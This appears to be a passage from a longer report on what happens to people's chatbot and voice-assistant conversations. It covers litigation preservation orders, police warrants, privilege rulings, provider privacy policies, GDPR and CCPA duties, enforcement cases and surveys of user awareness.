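In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles without permission to train AI models. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence, partly to see how often the chatbot reproduced its articles. It worried that users who had obtained articles this way might delete their chats.

On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as API customers without a zero data retention agreement. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with such an agreement, since OpenAI had no stored output to preserve for those API customers.

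For everyone else, OpenAI no longer erased deleted chats within the usual 30 days. If the woman had discussed her test result in a temporary chat in June 2025, OpenAI would have had to keep that too. She wasn't a party to the lawsuit and probably didn't know that a dispute about newspaper articles affected her medical questions. OpenAI objected to the order on privacy grounds and said that only a small legal and security team could access the preserved data.

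OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, and it went back to its normal deletion periods. It still had to keep the data from April to September 2025 that it had already set aside under the order. Chats that users deleted that summer may therefore have been kept longer than many chats from the following year.

OpenAI and the newspapers separately disputed which chats the newspapers could examine. The plaintiffs asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. It later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026.

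The newspapers had a reasonable argument for getting the irrelevant chats too, because to work out how often ChatGPT reproduces articles, they also needed to count the conversations where it doesn't. The order limited the harm, since only people involved in the case could see the logs and OpenAI had to de-identify them first. But as with the chats that contractors review, removing names doesn't make every conversation anonymous.

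### Police requests and legal privilege

Police have sought recordings from voice assistants for about a decade. In an Arkansas case, investigators sought recordings from an Amazon Echo in a house where a man had died in 2015. Amazon resisted, arguing that requests to Alexa and its replies deserved protection as free speech. It handed over the recordings in 2017 after the defendant agreed, so the court never ruled on that argument. Prosecutors later dropped the murder charge.

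An accidental recording by an Echo could help prove a crime or clear a suspect, but police can't expect the device to have recorded a whole evening.

Investigators can get much longer records from chatbots. In October 2025, Forbes reported on what it described as the first known US federal warrant asking OpenAI for information about a ChatGPT user. The suspect in a child abuse investigation had told an undercover agent about some of his prompts, and the agents wanted to know which account they came from. Investigators usually use a warrant to find out what a known suspect said. Identifying a user from his prompts is possible only if the provider keeps chats in a form it can search and link to an account.

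Asking a chatbot about a legal problem may not be as confidential as asking a lawyer, though people may assume it is. In the United States, attorney-client privilege generally protects private communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice, and a chatbot isn't a lawyer.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case in New York, the defendant had used Claude to prepare documents about his defense and later shared them with his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that attorney-client privilege didn't protect the documents, because Claude wasn't an attorney and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to others, including government authorities. Rakoff also rejected protection under the "work product" rule, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit, because the defendant's lawyers hadn't directed him to prepare the documents.

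A federal court in Michigan reached a different result the same month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case. The plaintiff, who was representing herself, had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The court held that the work product rule protected this material, and that sharing it with ChatGPT was not the same as giving it to her opponent.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Michigan plaintiff was doing work a lawyer would otherwise have done, whereas the New York defendant had lawyers who hadn't asked for the documents. Neither decision binds courts in the rest of the country. If the woman thought the hospital had made a mistake and asked a chatbot whether she could sue, she couldn't count on keeping that conversation from the hospital's lawyers.

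## What providers disclose and what the law requires of them

Providers explain what they do with people's words mainly in their privacy policies. Few users read them, but judges and regulators do. The judge in the *Heppner* fraud case, for instance, relied partly on Anthropic's privacy policy.

Users may not learn how a provider uses their data from its main privacy policy alone. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) needed six documents to work out how OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations, because OpenAI had put some of the details in a data processing addendum and four help pages.

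### The Stanford study of six developers

King and colleagues at Stanford University compared the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers started with each company's main policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to related pages. They then opened an account with each chatbot and collected the policies shown there, which brought the total to 28 documents. They labelled the passages by hand, using categories based mostly on California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's labels. They didn't use language models for the labelling because the models might make things up.

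All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, counting a change Anthropic announced while the study was under way. Business customers were generally exempt. Microsoft was the only company that described removing certain kinds of personal details from chats before training, and the only one that ruled out training on uploaded files. Meta set no fixed time limit on retention, saying it kept data "as long as we need it".

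Policies on teenagers varied by company. Anthropic didn't accept users under 18, Microsoft didn't train on their data, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they agreed. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI stated no exception for users aged 13 and over, so King and colleagues inferred that these companies probably trained on teenagers' chats too.

The study's text and its summary tables disagree on several points:

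| Question | In the text | In the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Does Amazon train on chats by default? | Apparently yes | Not specified |
| Does OpenAI train on uploaded files? | It may | Not specified |
| Does Google train on uploaded images? | It may | No |
| Does Google offer a way to opt out of training? | No clear one | Yes |
| Does Amazon allow accounts for teenagers? | Yes, from age 13 | No |
| Which companies keep some chats indefinitely? | Apparently all six | Amazon, Meta and OpenAI |

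Some of these differences come from vague policies. Amazon's written policies didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot about using people's interactions to improve services, "including AI models". The finding that all six companies train by default is therefore less certain for Amazon than for the other five. The rows on Google's images and Amazon's teenagers look like plain mistakes in one of the two places.

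Several findings are also out of date. By October 2026, Google's notice for Gemini described a clear way to refuse training, the Keep activity setting. OpenAI and Anthropic have since described how they filter personal details out of chats, and Anthropic has confirmed that people review some chats. The main finding still holds for ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, which all trained on consumers' chats by default under their most recent terms.

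### An audit of Google Home, Alexa and Siri

For *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices*, De Clark, Bobkova and Shrestha (2026) set up three voice assistants (a Google Home Mini, an Amazon Echo Dot and Siri on a MacBook) in September and October 2025, using new accounts in Canada. Three evaluators gave each assistant zero, one or two points on seven aspects of its privacy controls, such as how easy they were to find and whether a user could undo a change. They used the same scale for the ten principles of Canada's federal privacy law, which include consent, limits on sharing and people's access to their own data.

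| | Google Home | Alexa | Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy controls (out of 14) | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Canadian privacy principles (out of 20) | 16 | 15 | 18 |
| Combined score (out of 1) | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Average time to turn off voice history | 95 seconds | 103 seconds | 140 seconds |

The times come from only three young adults, who also tried to delete commands and find out how each company shared data. Siri took longest partly because Apple puts the relevant switch outside the Siri menu. The participants learned that turning off Alexa's voice history might not take effect for up to 36 hours.

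De Clark and colleagues' scores are weak evidence for the trade-off they see between usability and compliance. The assistants differed by one point on privacy controls, because only Google immediately confirmed each change. Alexa did no better than Siri on privacy controls and three points worse on the legal principles.

The evaluators also had to rely largely on the companies' own descriptions. All three got full marks for security because they described their encryption clearly, which doesn't show how well they protect the data. Siri got full marks for consent because Apple didn't sign users up for optional services automatically. But Apple may keep and review transcripts from users who never opted in.

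### What outsiders can't check

Outside researchers can find out a lot about what leaves a device, as the tests of smart speakers and chatbot websites showed. By trying out Nova, King and colleagues also found that Amazon let search engines index chats that users had shared, with the users' names removed. But once content is on a provider's servers, outsiders mostly have to rely on what the provider says happens to it. De Clark and colleagues note that a light tells users when a speaker is recording, but they get no signal when the company stores, shares or deletes the recording.

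Deletion is particularly hard to check. A deleted chat disappears from the user's history, but the user can't look for copies in backups, monitoring logs or a reviewer's files. In their test, De Clark and colleagues counted participants as having verified a privacy change once the screen confirmed it. People in the EU and California can ask a company for a copy of their data. If a deleted chat is in the copy, the company has kept it, but its absence proves little because the company may have kept a version that it no longer connects to the account.

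Outsiders cannot inspect the data that trained a commercial model. King and colleagues found no details in the companies' policies about how they store chats before training or when they separate the chats from users' identities. A California law that took effect in 2026 requires developers to publish only high-level summaries of their training data, and the researchers expected it to achieve little.

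It is also unclear how many people read chats. The public learned about OpenAI's hundreds of contractors only from the leaked Project Lily documents.

### The providers' side

Providers have some good reasons for keeping these things private. If they published exactly how their safety software selects chats, people could use that information to avoid it. An outsider with enough access to confirm that chats had been deleted could also read any that remained.

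The larger providers also pay outside auditors to check their security. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have auditors test theirs against a standard called SOC 2. The auditors look at whether a company follows the procedures it has described, such as removing access when an employee leaves. These audits are evidence about security, but they usually can't show whether a particular deleted chat helped to train a model. Companies also tend to show the full reports only to customers who agree to keep them confidential.

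Breaking a promise to business customers could also be very expensive, because a customer such as a bank could sue for breach of contract or switch to a competitor. Anthropic changed its 30-day retention rule within three months because business customers objected. A large provider therefore seems unlikely to secretly train on these customers' data.

This is less reassuring for someone with a personal account. She can't negotiate the terms, would probably never find out if the provider broke them, and would have little to gain from suing over one conversation, so she depends much more on regulators.

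### Duties under EU and California law

The main law in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The United States has no comparable federal law. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals and insurers but generally not chatbots to which patients upload their own letters. King and colleagues used the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) as their standard because they consider it the most comprehensive privacy law in the country.

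| Duty | GDPR | CCPA |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell people what the company does with their data, why, on what legal basis and for how long | Publish the kinds of data collected in the past 12 months, their sources, the purposes and who receives them |
| Purpose | Use data only for the stated purposes or compatible ones | Collect and use only what the stated purposes reasonably require |
| Consent | Have consent or another legal basis for every use | Adults' consent is generally not needed, but they can opt out of the sale or sharing of their data |
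| Deletion | Delete data on request in many situations, such as when the company no longer needs it | Delete data on request, with exceptions |

The CCPA mostly applies to companies with more than about $27 million in annual revenue or data on very large numbers of people. The small developer of the letter app may therefore have no duties under it. The GDPR has no minimum company size.

The main difference between the two laws is that the GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis before it collects personal data, while the CCPA usually lets it collect the data first and deal with people's objections later. Every company in the Stanford study that mentioned the GDPR claimed a "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent. To rely on this basis, a company must need the data for a legitimate purpose that people's rights don't outweigh. People can also object, which is one reason for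 providers to offer an opt-out from training.

A company that relies on a legitimate interest to use health data normally also needs the person's explicit consent, or has to fit one of a few narrow exceptions. If a woman in Europe shared a hospital letter with a chatbot and the provider trained on it because she hadn't changed a default setting, it would be hard to call that explicit consent. The provider could argue that it doesn't seek out health data and tries to filter it, but health is one of the most common subjects of chatbot conversations, so the provider should expect to receive some.

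Neither law specifies what a company must do about a model trained on data that has since been deleted. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has sometimes made companies delete both personal data and the algorithms they built with it. King and colleagues count three such cases, none of which involved a major developer of language models.

### When a voice becomes biometric data

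The GDPR and the CCPA both give extra protection to voice data used to identify people. If Amazon only transcribes "message my brother that the results are back", the recording is personal data but does not count as biometric data under these rules. If Alexa compares the recording with stored voice profiles to work out who is speaking, Amazon normally needs explicit consent under the GDPR. Under the CCPA, voice data used this way counts as sensitive, and people have a right to limit how companies use such data.

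These rules fit a feature like voice ID quite well, because the user sets it up on purpose. They fit visitors less well, because the software has to analyze a voice to find out that it doesn't belong to anyone in the household, and visitors usually haven't agreed to anything.

A company could also estimate someone's mood or health from a recording without identifying the speaker, and the biometric rules wouldn't cover this. In Europe, a guess about an illness would probably still count as health data, but a guess about mood might get no special protection under either law.

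### How the duties divide between developer and provider

The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", the company that decides why and how to use the data, and fewer on the "processor", which handles the data for the controller. The CCPA makes a similar distinction between a "business" and its "service provider".

If the woman uploads her letter to ChatGPT through a personal account, OpenAI is the controller, so it must give her the notice, have the legal basis and answer her deletion request. If she uses the letter app, the developer is normally the controller and OpenAI is its processor. OpenAI must then follow the developer's instructions, keep the letter secure and tell the developer about a breach. If OpenAI used the letter for its own purposes against those instructions, it would become a controller for that use.

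This arrangement gives people one company to deal with, but that company may be the least able to help them. A developer with two employees can't answer a deletion request properly unless it knows which of OpenAI's features store files and for how long.

The developer also has to tell users who receives their data, but its notice can refer to "AI service providers" without naming OpenAI. The woman could find out by asking the developer, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that people who request this information are generally entitled to the recipients' actual names.

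The woman herself has no duties toward her mother under the GDPR, which doesn't cover purely personal activities. Her mother can demand that the developer delete information about her, but she would first have to know that her daughter had uploaded the letter.

### Children's Alexa recordings

In May 2023, the FTC and the US Department of Justice accused Amazon of breaking the law on children's online privacy. They alleged that Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default and sometimes kept the transcripts after parents asked it to delete the recordings. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. It also had to delete inactive child accounts and stop improving its products with data that parents had asked it to delete.

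More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, so the payment came to about $31 per child. Amazon could easily afford that, and the other terms probably mattered more. The case also shows why independent checks on deletion would be useful. A parent who saw a recording disappear from the app could not have known that a transcript remained.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act covers only children under 13 and requires a company to delete any of their data that it no longer needs. Adults who use Alexa have no equivalent federal protection, although the FTC can act against a company that deceives them about deletion.

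### Italy's fine against OpenAI

According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), Italy's data protection authority opened its case after press reports about a bug in ChatGPT on March 20, 2023. The bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats. The regulator temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, then lifted the ban in April on several conditions.

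Italy's privacy watchdog fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. Constantin reports that €9 million of this was for processing personal data without an adequate legal basis. The regulator also accused OpenAI of failing to report a data breach, inform people properly or check users' ages, and ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, and appealed.

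A court in Rome, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026, on jurisdictional grounds unrelated to how OpenAI had treated people's data. When a company has its European base in one EU country, that country's regulator normally leads cases that affect several countries. Ireland's regulator had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The court ruled that Italy's regulator should have handed the case over at that point, even though it had opened the case lawfully and the alleged violations were older.

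The court annulled the order on the first of OpenAI's ten objections, without needing the others. The law firm ADVANT Nctm notes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) that other countries' regulators had already sent their files to Ireland, and it expects the Irish regulator to take up the Italian allegations as well. One good reason to have a single regulator in charge is that a company could otherwise face more than two dozen investigations into the same product. In this case, however, it means that three years of proceedings produced no ruling on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training ChatGPT on people's data.

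Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts one European fine over generative AI, issued by Italy's data protection regulator and no longer in force. The count omits the €5 million fine that the same regulator imposed in 2025 on Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, but even with that fine included, there has been little enforcement.

According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, a Luxembourg court also annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon in March 2026, in a case about advertising. The court confirmed that Amazon had violated the GDPR but found that the regulator hadn't assessed whether the company was negligent.

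### The duty to inform people before sharing

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on September 4, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified companies' duty to tell people who may receive their data. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, without having told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte might receive their comments.

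The court held that coded data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't work out whom it concerns. But the agency could still identify the people who had commented, so it had to tell them about possible recipients when it collected their comments. The court then sent the case back to a lower court.

Constantin applies this to the contractors who read ChatGPT conversations. Even if a contractor couldn't identify the person who wrote a prompt, OpenAI would still have had to inform that person when it collected the prompt. This seems right, although the ruling concerned an EU agency and no court has yet applied it to chatbot reviewers. The ruling also doesn't settle how prominent the information must be, so it is unclear whether a sentence on a help page is enough.

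### Proposed changes to EU law

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The part on AI regulation took effect in July 2026, but the part that would change the GDPR is not yet law. On October 21, EU governments agreed on their position, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

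KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes what the governments want:

- The GDPR would state that companies can rely on a legitimate interest to develop and run AI. They would still have to weigh it against people's interests, and people could object to any use of their data for AI, whatever its legal basis.
- Training data could contain health data and other sensitive data only incidentally. A company that found some would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's replies and away from third parties.
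- Coded data would not count as personal data for a third party who couldn't identify anyone from it. Processors would remain covered, which should include contractors who review chats on a provider's behalf.
- Companies would have to report a breach to regulators only if it was likely to pose a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours instead of 72.

White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Commission had also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but that the governments refused.

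For chatbot users, the second change could matter most. People could disagree about whether a hospital letter that a user deliberately uploads is "incidental". If it is, a provider might be able to train on such material without explicit consent, as long as it made a real effort to remove what it found. If it isn't, the change would do little to help providers that train on medical conversations.

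The governments were divided about AI training. In April 2026 they opposed adding the clause on legitimate interest, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, and six months later they accepted a version of it. The European data protection authorities had called the clause unnecessary in February but supported the looser rules on reporting breaches, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The privacy group noyb objected much more strongly, and its *AI* (2026) calls the plan "digital expropriation".

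That phrase overstates how much would change, because providers already rely on legitimate interest and people would keep the right to object. But the clause would make training by default harder to challenge in court, and the right to object helps only people who know they have it.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position. Germany objected mainly over trade secrets, so its vote is weak evidence of its views on AI training. Parliament was expected to settle its position in February 2027, but by December 7, 2026 a split in its largest political group had stopped the talks, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a page from Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv. Until Parliament and the governments agree, providers must follow the current GDPR, including its stricter rules for health data.

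## What users know and whether privacy worries keep them from using voice

Users can refuse training, delete chats or avoid a service only if they know what it does with their words. In recent surveys, between a third and half of people knew that chatbots train on conversations, and far fewer knew they could opt out. Many people worry about privacy but use these services anyway. They may accept the risk, feel helpless about it, or not understand it.

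### What people believe happens to their chats

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 British adults in the summer of 2024, a sample matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. They then questioned 906 people who used a chatbot at least once a week. Only 35.8% knew that companies could train models on what users typed, while 53.8% didn't know either way and 10.5% believed it didn't happen. 14.1% knew they could opt out.

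Awareness may have grown since then. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, nearly half knew that most chatbots train on conversations by default (53% didn't know or weren't sure). But only 25% knew that law enforcement can subpoena chats. DuckDuckGo also listed six facts about how companies store, review and disclose conversations, including that employees can read them. Of all respondents, 43% knew none of the six, as did a third of self-described active AI users.

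DuckDuckGo recommends its own chatbot service, Duck.ai, in the same announcement, so it benefits if people seem badly informed about competing services. Its sample also included people who never use chatbots. Still, its results are fairly close to those of Grosse and Ebert, who had no product to sell.

Interviews give a better idea of what people imagine. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans, 14 women and four non-binary people, for at least an hour each. All had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, and half lived in states that ban abortion. All 18 were unsure about some of what the companies did with their data. Fifteen thought the company would probably keep copies of a chat after they deleted it. When asked how they would delete one, some suggested closing the browser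 or telling the chatbot to delete it, though one of them wouldn't have been very confident that it had worked.

People also overestimate their legal protection. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) found in 21 interviews that people who used chatbots for mental health support often assumed health privacy law covered these conversations. It also cites surveys by Joseph Turow in which 75% of people wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy doesn't share their information with other companies.

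| Belief | Who held it | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps copies of deleted chats | 15 of the 18 people interviewed by Kaleva and colleagues | Partly. Most copies go within about a month, but some last for years |
| Closing the browser deletes a chat | Some of the same 18 people | Not if the chat is saved to an account |
| Companies don't train on chats | 10.5% of the users surveyed by Grosse and Ebert | Usually not for personal accounts, unless the user opts out |
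| US health privacy law protects chats | Many of the people interviewed for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* | Generally not |

People tend to overestimate how much the law protects them and to underestimate how effective deletion is. Someone who thinks deleting a chat is pointless may leave it on the server for years.

Much of the evidence on smart speakers is older. *Privacy across the boundary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two studies from 2019. In one, many owners didn't know that companies stored their recordings permanently or that they could listen to the recordings themselves. In the other, people often understood only what happened inside their home and didn't realize that a distant server processed their commands. Both studies predate LLM assistants, and news reports about human review that year may have taught some owners more.

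### How many people use the settings

Providers' own data would be the best evidence on the use of privacy settings, but Amazon's figure for "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" is a poor guide because most customers couldn't turn that setting on. Other figures are mostly self-reported by users.

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. They showed each person descriptions of four out of nine privacy and security controls, and asked about past use:

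| Control | Share who had used it in emotional conversations |
|---|---|
| Deleting a conversation | 46% |
| Deleting the account and all its data | 25% |
| Opting out of training | 14% |
| Processing on the device only | 4% |

About 157 people saw each control, so the 14% who had opted out of training were only about 22 people. The participants regularly told a chatbot about their anxiety, depression or relationships, so they had more reason than most to look for the setting. The share among all users could well be lower.

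Only three of the 18 people in the reproductive health interviews had actively used their chatbot's privacy and security settings. Fifteen had protected themselves by withholding information. One said, "I wanted to ask Copilot about miscarriage, but I didn't". Another described giving the chatbot general information and getting general information back.

Leaving out sensitive details is a sensible protection because it doesn't depend on the provider keeping a promise, but many people do it only some of the time. Among British users who used a chatbot in their free time, 36.7% said they never entered anything sensitive, 13% said they always removed sensitive details, and 25.8% said they never removed them. People removed details more often at work. These answers may overstate how careful users are because, as Grosse and Ebert point out, somebody who asks a chatbot for help with depression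 may not think of that as sharing sensitive information.

Some settings are hard to find. On the MacBook that De Clark and colleagues tested, the switch that lets Apple review Siri recordings was in the general privacy settings under "Analytics & Improvements", a heading that few people would associate with someone listening to their voice. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025), a study of online discussions, found that some people couldn't work out how to turn training off, others complained that frequent policy changes altered their defaults, and paying subscribers felt especially cheated.

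Other people find the setting that turns off training but decide not to use it. A Gemini user quoted in *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) complained that turning off training also meant losing all chat history, which made the product "effectively unusable". A low opt-out rate therefore doesn't show how many people are happy for a company to train on their chats.

Li and colleagues also measured how often people complain about privacy. They collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, published between November 2022 and June 2025, and had a language model sort the problems users described. Privacy made up 3.85% of these problems, compared with about 60% for wrong or unreliable answers. The language model chose the same category as human readers in 87% of test cases, so the exact figure for such a small category is uncertain, but only a very large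 error would put privacy near the top.

Users can see when an answer is wrong, but they aren't told when a contractor reads their chat, so they have much less to complain about on Reddit when it comes to privacy. The small number of privacy complaints there therefore doesn't show that users hardly care about it.

### Which protections reassure people

Kwesi and colleagues also asked people to imagine a new chatbot with one of the nine controls. Participants rated how the control would change their willingness to use the chatbot for emotional support and how protected they would feel. The researchers used odds ratios to compare each control with the option to delete a conversation. A ratio of 0.25 means the odds of a higher rating were a quarter of those for deletion.

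| Control | Willingness to use | Feeling of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a conversation | 1 | 1 |
| Deleting the account and all its data | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Anonymous chat | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Extra login step, such as a code sent by text | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| Opting out of training | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Processing on the device only | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The paper describes the lowest-ranked controls as reducing people's willingness to use a chatbot. The comparison is with deletion, not with having no control, so the ratios don't show that local processing would discourage anyone from using one.

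This ranking is almost the reverse of how well the options protect users from the provider. Local processing keeps users' words from ever reaching the provider, while deletion happens only after the provider has received them and can leave copies behind. Confusion explains part of the ranking. One participant thought local processing meant continuing a conversation on another device, and another thought it made the chatbot faster. Several didn't know whether training affected only their own chatbot or everyone's.

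But many participants were worried about people they knew rather than the provider. They mentioned a "snoopy spouse", relatives who knew their phone's password, and friends who might pick up the phone and ask the chatbot about them. Deleting a conversation works well against this kind of snooping, which local processing does nothing to stop. So some of the participants who preferred deletion made a sensible choice for the worry they had.

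The option to delete data can be risky because it reassures people. Kwesi and colleagues cite earlier research on a "control paradox", in which people who get more control over their data disclose more of it. If the woman uploads a hospital letter only because she can delete it later, she is exposed to anything that can happen to the letter before she deletes it.

### How worry changes when data leaves the home

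Zhang and colleagues asked 412 people in China to rate the privacy risk of many kinds of home voice assistant data, depending on where the data went, from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest). They then interviewed 40 of the participants.

| Where the data goes | Average perceived risk |
|---|---|
| Stays on the device | 4.59 |
| Moves within the home network | 4.55 |
| Travels over the internet | 4.89 |
| Reaches the company behind the assistant | 4.66 |
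| Reaches other companies | 4.85 |

People perceived more risk when data left the home, and more again when it passed from the assistant's company to other companies. This was true for all five groups of functions, such as health and shopping, and age, gender and education made little difference. In the interviews, people called these other companies "strangers", and one compared sharing data with them to an assistant that gossips with advertisers.

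Perceived risk rose by only 0.34 and 0.19 points on a seven-point scale at these boundaries, though Zhang and colleagues write that it "surged". People already rated the risk above the middle of the scale for data that never left the device, perhaps because they didn't believe it would stay on the device or disliked the device collecting it at all. Since almost every request to a cloud assistant leaves the home, the ratings suggest that people see cloud processing as somewhat riskier than local processing, but they don't suggest that many would refuse to use a cloud assistant.

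Risk ratings also depended on whether a feature needed the data. Sending location data to call a taxi raised the perceived risk by 0.28 points, while sending account details to view a map raised it by 0.56. One participant described sharing location for a taxi as an agreed exchange for the service.

When the researchers specified that the data was encrypted on its way over the internet, perceived risk fell to about the level for data that stayed at home. Encryption in transit doesn't justify that much reassurance, because the company that receives the data can normally still read it, as some interviewees pointed out. Promises to anonymize data helped less when other companies received it, because people doubted that a company they didn't know would keep to the rules.

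Most participants were aged 26 to 45 and had a university degree. Each rated at least 35 kinds of data, which probably tired them. The study also measured only how risky participants thought things were, not what they did in response.

### Why some people stay away

About half of American adults now use AI chatbots and about a third have a smart speaker, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026). For Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), researchers surveyed 5,119 adults in February and asked the 51% who never used chatbots about five possible reasons:

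| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about how companies will use their personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust the accuracy of the answers | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

Privacy comes a close second, but trusting the companies would not necessarily lead half of these people to start using chatbots, because most gave several reasons. Since 60% named lack of interest as a major reason, at most 40% can have named privacy as a major reason but not lack of interest. That is about a fifth of all American adults, and the real share is probably much smaller because the two groups must overlap a lot. Only 21% of non-users thought they were at least somewhat likely to try a chatbot in the next year.

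Europeans who don't use internet-connected devices mention privacy much less. In Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things by individuals*, 41% said in 2024 that they had no need for such devices, while 9% mentioned cost, 8% privacy and 7% security. Part of the gap may be because connected devices include things like thermostats. Another part is probably because Pew asked people to rate each reason separately, and people easily agree that privacy is a concern when asked directly.

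In a 2026 Circana survey, 35% of respondents didn't want AI on their devices, according to Tom's Hardware's *One third of consumers reject AI on their devices*. The most common reason was that they didn't need it, but 59% of those who didn't want AI worried about privacy and 43% about cost.

#### Smart speakers

The research on smart speakers is mostly older. In 2018, Lau and colleagues interviewed owners and non-owners, and many of the non-owners saw no use for a speaker or didn't trust the companies that made them. Ofcom's *Smart speakers research*, a set of interviews for the British communications regulator, found that non-users mainly saw a speaker as an unnecessary luxury, with a few mentioning privacy or cost as a secondary reason. Many owners had received theirs as a gift or bought it on special offer, so they may never have weighed the risks before getting one.

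*Privacy Concerns Rise Significantly as 1-in-3 Consumers Cite it as Reason* (2020) reports that 33% of American adults named worry about recording as a top reason for not buying a smart speaker, more than twice the share in 2018. News stories in 2019 about contractors listening to recordings are a likely cause, though the survey can't confirm it. Existing owners had also become more worried.

Privacy seems to matter most to people who would otherwise like to have a speaker. *6 Reasons Consumers Don’t Own Smart Speakers, and Which Ones Matter* describes surveys by Edison Research of people who wanted one but hadn't bought it. The share put off by the device always listening rose from 36% to 55%, and the share who feared that the government could listen rose from 34% to 40%. This helps explain why the surveys disagree so much. Most people without a speaker have no use for one, so they never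 start worrying about its privacy. When those people are excluded, privacy becomes one of the main obstacles to buying one.

### Speaking compared with typing

None of these surveys asked why someone who already uses an assistant might type a request instead of saying it. They could avoid voice because the assistant mishears them, because they are in a library, or because they don't want a company to have a recording of their voice. These reasons call for different remedies. Better speech recognition would help someone who is often misheard, but a promise to delete every recording would not help someone in a library.

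People nearby can also overhear voice commands. If someone dictates "message my brother that the results are back" on a train, other passengers hear it, whereas only the companies involved might see a typed message. A person could therefore avoid voice for privacy reasons without being worried about Amazon or Apple. Pew found that only 3% of non-users saw judgment by others as a major reason for not using chatbots, but the question was about using chatbots at all, so it doesn't show how many people avoid talking to one in public.

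At home, voice may even make people less cautious. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment that varied whether people communicated with an assistant by voice or text and how sensitive the information was. They infer that speaking with an assistant can make it seem more like a social companion and improve people's attitude to it, which may hide the privacy risks. But the experiment measured attitudes, and participants couldn't choose between speaking and typing.

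Other researchers have tried to estimate how much privacy worries reduce the use of voice assistants. In a typical adoption model, people rate how useful an assistant is, how risky it seems and whether they intend to use it, and the researchers estimate how strongly the first two ratings predict the third. Zhang and colleagues summarize one such model, in which people tended to ignore possible risks and prioritize how well they expected the assistant to perform. They also mention a study in which letting people customize their privacy settings generally increased trust, but could backfire with privacy-conscious users unless those users could also control the content.

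These models share a weakness. Someone who likes an assistant may rate it as more useful, less risky and more worth using, which would make the ratings correlate even if worry itself had no effect on use. Most people also answer such surveys in a calm moment, not when their hands are busy and voice would be convenient.

### Worried people who keep using AI

Surveys regularly find that AI use and worry about privacy are both widespread. S&P Global's *Are we the data?* (2026) describes a 451 Research survey in which 54% of American consumers had used generative AI and 51.3% named risks to their data privacy as a concern about its future. Data privacy was the most common of more than a dozen concerns, ahead of fraud and job losses.

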